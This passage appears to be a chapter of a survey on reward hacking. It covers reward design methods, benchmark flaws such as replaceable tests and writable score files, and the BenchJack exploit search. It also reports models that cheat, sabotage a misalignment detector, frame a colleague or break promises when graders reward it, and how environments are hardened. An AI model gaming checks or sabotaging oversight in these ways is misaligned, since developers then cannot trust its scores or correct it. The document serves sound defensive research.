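The rewards that worked only in easy layouts suggest that a designer's formula may be good evidence of what the designer wants in the situations they had in mind, but poor evidence of what they want in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) builds on this idea with a method that estimates how well different possible true rewards would explain why the designer wrote this formula for the training environment. A candidate becomes more probable if an agent following the formula in that environment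 would behave well according to that candidate. In a new environment, the agent plans cautiously, taking all the plausible candidates into account.

Suppose a designer trains a delivery robot in summer, using a reward that subtracts 1 point per metre of path. The designer never thought about ice, so the reward subtracts nothing for it. In winter, the robot can take 30 metres of path or a 10-metre shortcut over ice, and the shortcut scores higher under the written reward. But the training environment contained no ice, so the designer would have written the same formula whether the true penalty for ice was 0, 1 or 20 points per metre. The shortcut might therefore lose 0, 10 or 200 points, while the path loses a certain 30, so a cautious robot takes the path.

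If the ice is harmless, the robot has wasted 20 or 30 points, and it will keep wasting points until somebody tells it more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report experiments suggesting that their approach can reduce both side effects and reward hacking. The loss in performance depends on how often unfamiliar things turn out to be safe. An agent may lose very little by being cautious in a dangerous environment, but it could lose a lot in a mostly harmless one that it has to explore.

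The agent's choice also depends on how it combines the candidates. Suppose the 20-point penalty has a probability of only 5 percent and the other two are equally likely. The average penalty for the shortcut is then 14.75 points, so an agent that maximises average reward takes it. An agent that prepares for the worst candidate, as in Liu, Sun and Zheng's robust training, still avoids it. Preparing for the worst candidate gives more protection against a rare disaster, but it gives up more reward when the disaster is unlikely.

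Designers can also supply better evidence of the reward they intend. With the method in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), they write a separate reward for each environment, and a program combines these into a probability distribution over possible true rewards. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that searches for environments likely to expose a fault in the reward and prompts the designer to revise it for them. In one such environment, the self-driving car crashed on a road with only two other cars. In tests starting from six initial environments, the method recovered better rewards than choosing environments at random or picking ones that looked difficult. These tests used simulated designers, and real designers may make less orderly mistakes. Each extra environment also takes more of their time.

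### Discounting rewards that look unreliable

Instead of working out what the designer meant, Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the appeal of actions whose value is uncertain. The agent keeps five separate estimates of how much each action will earn, and three annotators rate the rewards. It then scores an action by

μ / [1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)],

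where μ is the average estimate, σ_m measures how much the five estimates disagree, and σ_h measures how much the annotators disagree. The other symbols set the strength of the discount. In the main experiments λ is 2 and both α and β are 0.5, so the score is simply μ / (1 + σ_m + σ_h). An action worth 10 with a total disagreement of 1.5 scores 4, so the agent prefers an action worth 6 with a disagreement of 0.2, which scores 5.

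The formula works only if values are positive. If both averages were negative, the uncertain action would score −4 and the reliable one −5, so the agent would prefer the uncertain action even though it is more harmful. A designer would have to shift the scale or subtract a penalty instead.

Singha tested the method on small grids with a goal worth 10 points and traps that gave a false reward of 4. On the largest grid, a standard agent visited traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes, while an agent using the new method visited them 274 times, or 93.6 percent less often. However, the new agent's average reward was only 1.23. If it had reached the goal in every episode, it would have averaged at least 2 points, even if it had used all 80 steps each time and received no trap rewards. The new agent therefore missed the goal at least some of the time, and it may have avoided the traps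 largely by achieving little.

Results for the smallest grid have a similar problem. The average true return was −4.0, which is what an agent would get by using all 40 steps without reaching the goal. Singha also puts the gap between observed and true returns at 3.2, although the printed returns of 9.1 and −4.0 differ by 13.1. These discrepancies make it hard to tell how well the agent did its job.

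The simulated annotators gave the agent a good deal of help. One of them was five times as noisy at the traps as elsewhere, so disagreement between annotators showed the agent which places to avoid. Without the annotators, the method still cut visits per episode from 16.2 to 4 on the smallest grid, so disagreement among the agent's own estimates also helps somewhat. Training took two to three times as long as for an agent with a single estimate. Very strong discounting made the agent explore less and lowered its return.

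The method works only if people or estimates disagree where the reward is wrong. That is a reasonable assumption in unfamiliar situations, but many faults produce no disagreement. Every observer of the robot hand that hovered in front of the camera could have made the same mistake. The CoastRunners score was exact, so more experience of the lagoon would only have made the agent's estimates more certain. Like the penalty for leaving a reference policy, discounting limits what the agent will try but does not correct the objective.

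### Choosing between a program and a learned judge

A designer can write a program to compute the reward, use a reward model, or have a language model grade the work. A program is usually the better choice when the result is enough to judge success, as when a car arrives without a collision or an equation has the right solution. The program's standard stays the same throughout training, and the designer can read the code and calculate what it rewards.

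Programs can also measure things that observers can't see. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, human ratings of whether a robot had completed its task had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark on simple jobs such as pressing a button, but only 0.36 for robots that assist patients. The paper attributes the lower correlation partly to quantities such as contact force, which are hard to judge from video. A model watching the same video would probably have the same difficulty, but a sensor could measure the force directly.

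A program can check only what somebody has managed to define. Wang and colleagues point out that checking only the final answer to a mathematics problem also rewards lucky guesses. Checking each step as well helps if the steps have a definite form, as in a computer-checked proof, but not if the designer wants a clear explanation for a beginner. The designer also has to protect the program from the agent it grades.

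Learned judges are more useful for qualities that people recognise but can't define, such as a natural way of walking. However, the judge may not have learned the right quality, and agents often find situations where it has not. According to Wang and colleagues, a reward model trained on human choices may favour an authoritative tone or neat formatting, while one trained on another model's choices inherits that model's biases. People may also disagree about the quality itself. The two raters' scores for robot behaviour had a correlation of 0.83 on whether a task was complete, but only 0.54 on whether the movement looked natural.

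Checking a learned reward is also difficult, because the obvious test is to compare it with the true reward, which the designer was unable to write down. Knox and colleagues suggest applying their checks to learned rewards as well. A designer can test whether a neural network gives a crash a higher return than a parked car without understanding how the network works.

Many tasks need both kinds of reward, but if the designer adds them together, they again have to decide how to weight them. If passing the tests earns a coding agent 5 points and a judge awards up to 10 for readable code, a readable program that fails the tests can outscore a less readable one that passes. The designer can avoid this by counting the judge's score only for programs that pass. The agent may still flatter the judge, but doing so can't make up for a failed test.

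## Building and checking training environments

A designer can choose the right objective for a coding agent and still reward faulty programs. Suppose the reward depends on tests that every correct program passes and every faulty one fails. If the agent can edit those tests, read the expected answers or change the recorded results, a faulty program can still earn full reward.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two validity conditions. A task is valid if an agent can complete it when, and only when, the agent has the ability being tested. An outcome check is valid if it passes the agent when, and only when, the agent has completed the task. Most of the evidence on how environments fail these conditions comes from benchmarks, because benchmarks are usually public and companies rarely publish their training environments.

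### Six recurring flaws

Often the agent and the scorer share files or even a running program. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of programming jobs, the tests were in a password-protected archive that the agent could access. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could replace the tests without knowing the password and score 100 percent without completing a single job. It is safer to copy the finished work out of the sandbox and score it somewhere the agent has never had access to.

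A model may also be able to look up the answers to its tasks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark on managing computer networks whose developers had published 5,000 questions together with the answers. The paper also cites the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, which was reported to have scored 81.4 percent on the software repair benchmark SWE-bench. The model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' version histories. Without the copied answers, it would have scored about 61 percent, or somewhat more if it could have solved some of those tasks itself. The remedy is to remove answers and later versions of the code from the sandbox, and to block internet access if the answers are online.

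Matching is too weak when the scorer only checks that the right answer appears somewhere in the reply. In τ-bench, where agents handle requests such as changing an airline ticket, an agent could pass a few tasks by printing the entire database. Scorers should require a short answer in a fixed format, and developers should test them on wrong answers that resemble right ones.

Incomplete tests can pass faulty work even if nobody tampers with them. KernelBench asks agents to write fast programs for graphics processors. Its tests varied the input's values but not its shape or memory layout, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. Some requests in τ-bench are impossible, and the scorer counted them as handled correctly if the database stayed the same. A program that did nothing therefore passed 38 percent of the airline tasks,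 more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Running a do-nothing agent on every task would have caught this with little effort.

Some scorers accept a result that the agent could have written itself. In FrontierSWE, another programming benchmark, the final score came from a file in a folder the agent could write to. The scorer should recompute the result from the submitted work, and an error during scoring should count as a failure.

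Finally, agents often have permissions they don't need. One part of AgentBench only compares answers to database questions, but its program ran with administrator rights and could control other software on the host machine. Such permissions rarely break a benchmark on their own, but they make other flaws more dangerous. An agent that can run code inside the scorer can change its score, and with these permissions it could also take over the machine.

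### Searching for flaws automatically

Wang, Li and colleagues sort flaws into eight classes. Six roughly match those above. The other two are scorers that run the agent's text as code and language-model judges that can treat part of an answer as grading instructions.

They built BenchJack, a tool released in May 2026 that uses a coding agent to look for these flaws. It first maps where the scorer handles anything the tested model controls, then checks those places against the eight classes, and finally tries to build an exploit that works on as many tasks as possible. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to the tested model.

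BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. Its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of a benchmark's security. In a benchmark of 500 tasks, twenty flaws that each affect a different task expose 4 percent of the tasks, while one flaw in a shared scorer can expose all of them.

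The researchers then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs blocked nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched again. The repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. On those four, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share down from near 100 percent to under 10 percent. It fell to zero on WebArena, which tests agents on websites, and OSWorld, which tests them on desktop software.

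The difference came mainly from the original designs of the four, which had features such as strong isolation and a fixed format for results. Where the agent and scorer ran in the same process, each patch was easy to get around, and the researchers concluded that only a redesign would help. They chose the four because the first repairs had worked there, so the result does not show what three rounds of repairs would achieve on a typical benchmark. A rate of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit, and a different attacker might find one.

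These percentages measure what an attacker could do after studying the scorer's code, not what agents usually do. That may be why they are so much higher than the 18 percent in Terminal Wrench.

### Two checklists compared

BenchJack's developers also published the Agent-Eval Checklist, 30 yes-or-no questions about isolation, the handling of the agent's output, judges, scoring, permissions and adversarial testing. One question is whether the scorer runs outside the agent's container, and another is whether an empty answer ever earns points. Nearly all the questions concern ways to get a score without doing the work.

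Zhu and colleagues' earlier Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers many of the same flaws but also includes checks that honest work can succeed, such as whether the tools are reliable, whether the reference answers are correct, and whether an automatic solver can complete each task. Another 13 items cover reporting, such as publishing the code and giving statistical uncertainty. When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, seven had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in their outcome checks, and all ten fell short on reporting.

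OSWorld shows why a developer needs to ask both kinds of question, because it had two faults and fixing either would have left the other in place. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in its web browser section no longer worked because the websites had changed, which lowered one agent's measured success rate in that section by 28 percentage points. BenchJack could also get a nearly perfect score on OSWorld without doing any of the tasks.

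The older checklist also led to repairs in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. One type of attack makes a database pause, but the scorer only checked whether the pause command appeared in a log, not whether the database had run it. This overstated success by 32.5 percentage points. Another type of attack had a suspiciously high success rate in trial runs, and the researchers found that agents could reach the target server directly instead of making the website contact it. Blocking that route lowered success rates by 10 points.

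### What hardening achieves

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* measured how much less often agents cheat after such repairs. Its author, Kunvar Thaman, ran the same tasks in an ordinary environment, modelled on common practice, and in a hardened one with four changes:

| Environment | Runs with an exploit (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.5 |
| Unneeded files removed | 4.1 |
| File names or intermediate values randomised | 5.2 |
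| Each step of the work verified | 4.4 |
| Scorer outside the sandbox, with strict formats and protected files | 3.8 |
| All four changes | 0.8 |

Agents solved 83.2 percent of tasks in the ordinary environment and 82.8 percent with all four changes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The changes therefore seem to have removed most of the exploits without making the tasks noticeably harder to solve honestly.

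The changes also worked better together than their separate effects would predict. If each had removed its share of exploits independently, about 1.3 percent of runs would still have contained an exploit, but Thaman observed only 0.8 percent. The most effective change alone would have left more than half of the exploits in place.

This is encouraging, but the same person designed the tasks, the rules for detecting exploits and the defences. Thaman expects diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits, which the detection rules might also miss. The agents were also finished models that did not train in the hardened environment. Training there might have led them to find whatever weaknesses remained.

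### From benchmarks to training

A training environment has much the same parts as a benchmark, so the remedies for shared files, leaked answers and weak tests apply to both. A successful exploit inflates the score in either case, but in training it also makes the model more likely to repeat the behaviour.

Training also gives an agent many more chances to find a flaw than a benchmark does. Suppose a model tries a certain exploit once in 10,000 attempts. If a benchmark runs each of its 500 tasks once, there is about a 5 percent chance that the exploit will appear. In a training run of a million attempts, the model would try it about 100 times even if its behavior never changed, and rewarding each success makes further tries more likely. A benchmark result with no exploits is therefore weak evidence that an environment is safe to train in.

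Broken tasks also do more harm in training than in benchmarks. An impossible task in a benchmark lowers the score of every model that doesn't cheat, but in training it teaches models to cheat, because nothing else earns a reward.

Some of the advice for benchmarks does not apply to training environments. Developers should freeze a benchmark so that results stay comparable, but a training team can and should change an environment as soon as it finds a flaw. Hiding tests from the agent is also less effective in training, because if the tests determine the reward, training gradually selects for whatever passes them. The team therefore needs separate tests that never affect the reward.

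*Automating ML for Science* (2026) combines several of these precautions in a project where agents try to improve published scientific models. Trial runs on the original code exposed shortcuts, which the researchers then closed. The agent improving a model cannot access the final test data, and a separate agent computes the score. Another agent inspects every run for gaming, and the researchers compared its judgement with people's.

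### When cheating spreads

A flaw left in one training task may also affect how a model behaves on others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that when cheating was introduced before reinforcement learning, it increased during that training and carried over to new kinds of task. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, models trained on one set of exploits became better at others. GPT-OSS models improved in this way whether or not the researchers asked them to cheat, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

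*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, reported a more serious effect. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour caused by narrow training, such as training a model to write insecure code. Anthropic told a pretrained model about several ways to cheat, either in its prompt or through additional training on invented documents. It then trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming environments, taken from its own production training, in which those methods worked.

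After the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in other situations, although nobody had trained it to. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to share its developers' values. When researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment.

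Three measures reduced the problem. The most direct was to prevent the cheating, for example by fixing the environments. The second was to use more varied safety training. Ordinary training on human preferences had made the model behave well in conversation but left it misaligned in programming tasks, so a test based only on conversation would have missed the misalignment. The third, inoculation prompting, changed what the training prompt said about cheating.

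Outsiders can't easily tell how general the result is, because Anthropic's environments, training methods and model are private. Anthropic also told the model about the exploits in advance, which could affect what the model learned from using them. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at AISI with open models (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). Most of their models learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent.

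One of their most misaligned models misbehaved in 12.8 percent of cases on average across six tests, but nearly 11 of those points came from a single test. In that test, the model is a trading assistant whose role will grow if a human colleague breaks the rules, and it framed the colleague in 65 percent of runs. Its rates on the other five tests were between 0 and 5.5 percent. For two of the four models, training on documents about cheating increased misbehaviour even before reinforcement learning began. Anthropic had not seen this increase. The documents themselves may therefore have caused some of the misbehaviour.

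In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, described two exploits in the prompt, and repeated each condition several times. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, while models trained in a repaired version of the environment did not. This is good evidence that a flaw in the environment can cause wider misbehaviour.

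The effect may depend on the details of the training. In another experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on more varied programming tasks without telling them about any exploits. Both models learned to cheat often but showed almost no broader misalignment. One possible explanation is that a model that learns a few universal tricks also learns that it is the sort of system that cheats, while a model that learns varied exploits learns them as separate techniques. The researchers could not rule out simpler explanations, such as too little training.

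### Permission to cheat

In inoculation prompting, developers tell a model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable. In one prompt, Jose and Stastny told the model that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learns to cheat, but it is following instructions when it does. Developers hope that training then no longer links cheating with disobedience or malice, and that the model will behave normally once they remove the prompt.

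In Anthropic's experiment, prompts that allowed cheating greatly reduced the wider misalignment, while prompts that strictly forbade it made the misalignment worse. Anthropic says it uses prompts that allow cheating when training Claude, as a backstop against exploits it has failed to detect. Jose and Stastny replicated the benefit. Their inoculated models cheated but were otherwise about as well aligned as models that had never learned to cheat.

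*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that a prompt must describe the unwanted behaviour to be effective. For a model trained to write insecure code, general and specific descriptions both worked, but an irrelevant prompt and a similar-looking placebo did not. Developers therefore need at least a rough idea of what might go wrong.

Not every replication has found a benefit from inoculation prompts. Golechha and colleagues tried six prompts, with one training run each, and the worst rates on two of their tests came from models trained with inoculation prompts. Models also learned to cheat sooner when the prompt encouraged it, so a method meant to limit the harm from cheating can increase cheating. In the experiment with Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, strict warnings against cheating had almost no effect on misalignment, unlike in Anthropic's study.

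More worryingly, inoculation may hide misalignment instead of preventing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained models on bad behaviour with an inoculation prompt and then tested them under other prompts. The models passed standard tests but misbehaved when the test prompt resembled the one from training, even if the test prompt was harmless or had the opposite meaning. The effect weakened but did not disappear when models learned from their own answers or from examples that included reasoning. Reinforcement learning usually has both features, so the problem may be smaller there, but the researchers tested only training on fixed examples.

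*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) raises a related objection. If the same prompt appears throughout training, a model may show what it learns mainly when that prompt is present. Misbehaviour would then drop in an ordinary test because the prompt had changed, whether or not the training prompt mentioned permission. The failure of the placebo prompt in *Inoculation Prompting* suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Still, developers should test an inoculated model with prompts similar to those from its training.

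Jose and Stastny also tried to give the permission in advance. They trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. In interviews and debates, the model seemed to accept this view. After it learned to cheat, however, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models trained without the documents. All four runs with the documents scored higher than all five without them, which would have a 1 in 126 chance of happening if the documents made no difference. A model's statements about cheating are therefore a poor guide to how further training will affect it.

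### Does the model follow the user or the grader?

Even in a perfect training environment, where the grader is always right, a model that does what users want behaves the same as one that does whatever it expects the grader to reward. The difference matters later, when the grader is faulty or absent.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to separate the two. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They measure this by training two copies of a model on invented articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a compact way of building lists in Python, and OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is

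grader gap = rate of compact lists in the first copy − rate in the second.

If the first copy uses compact lists in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap.

The opposing preference is essential because, if the documents mentioned only the grader, a helpful model might reasonably infer that users wanted compact lists too. Models made such inferences in early trials. The researchers also checked the method on three models, which they had trained to please the user, the grader and the leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

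They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its capability training, before any safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time if its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent if they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points during training.

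Training in gameable environments can have a similar effect. A version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned to cheat had a grader gap of 86 points on coding style, compared with 33 for the original. A version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned to cheat, but less thoroughly, changed much less, according to the researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026).

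These measurements don't apply directly to the released o3, which had further training, and the increase varied from one coding test to another. The two sets of documents might also have differed in some way the researchers missed. But it is hard to find another explanation for the result of the promise test, in which the late version was honest mainly when it expected honesty to be rewarded. The researchers recommend checking for reward-seeking throughout training, since a reward-seeking model may look excellent in any test that it recognises as graded.

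### Reviewing one coding task

Suppose a team is building a training environment in which an agent must repair a library's late-fee program. The fee is €0.20 for each day a book is late, excluding days when the library is closed, up to a maximum of €10. The program wrongly charges for Sundays. In the first draft, the prompt reads "Fix the late fees", the project folder contains six tests, and the scorer runs them in the agent's sandbox and reads the result from a file.

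The reviewer begins with the intended outcome. The program should give the right fee for any loan, and its other functions should still work. The team does not care how the agent achieves this or whether it adds tests of its own. The prompt should state the fee rules in full, because an agent can't be expected to guess the €10 limit.

Six visible tests are easy to special-case, so the team writes a verifier that generates 200 loans and compares each fee with that of a correct program. At first the loans are all between 1 and 30 days late, so the largest possible fee is under €6 and a program that ignores the fee limit passes every test. The limit applies only after 50 open days, so the generator must include much longer delays. It must also include enough Sundays for the original, faulty program to fail.

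For isolation, the team copies the submitted program into a fresh container once the agent has finished. The program receives the loans and returns a list of fees. A separate process, which the program can't reach, holds the correct fees and compares them with the returned ones. It accepts only numbers, and counts a crash or a missing fee as a failure. The team also deletes later versions of the project from its history, turns off internet access and runs the agent without administrator rights.

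To check that the task is solvable, the team applies its own repair in the sandbox and scores it 20 times. Two runs fail because the program uses today's date for books that are still on loan, and those runs went past midnight. The team fixes the date. It then asks a programmer who has seen only the prompt to do the task. Her program fails because she excluded public holidays as well as Sundays. The library is closed on those days, so her reading is reasonable and the team's program is wrong. Without this check, the environment would have rewarded only agents that guessed the team's mistake or found a way to cheat. The team corrects its program and gives agents a way to report that a task seems faulty.

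In the adversarial trial, the team runs an agent that does nothing, which should earn no reward, and then tells a strong agent to pass without repairing the program. A person reads every successful attempt. After each repair to the environment, the team searches for new exploits instead of only retrying the old one, because BenchJack often found another. The team could also borrow from EleutherAI's collection of programming problems, which pairs deliberately weak verifiers with a secure one. Any program that passes a weak verifier but fails the secure one is worth inspecting. The team keeps the records of the trial's attempts away from the model it will train.

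Monitoring starts when training does. A second person writes 50 more loans by hand, and the team scores every saved version of the model on them without using the results as reward. Suppose the pass rate rises from 45 to 92 percent on the rewarded tests but only from 44 to 61 percent on the separate loans. The gap has grown from 1 to 31 percentage points, so the model is probably exploiting something in the verifier or the generator. People should then read a sample of the successful attempts, including some that no detector flagged. The team also tests saved versions on unrelated tasks and measures their grader gap from time to time, because a score on library fees doesn't measure changes in the model's wider behaviour.

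A team that finds an exploit should repair the environment first. It could also penalise attempts that a detector flags, but training would still reward the exploits that the detector misses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared such penalties with inoculation prompting in a small model that could overwrite its tests. The best methods performed about as well as training in an environment without the flaw. After the repair, the team should return to a version of the model saved before the exploit became common. Continuing from the latest version would save some computing time, but the model would keep the habits that the faulty rewards had reinforced.
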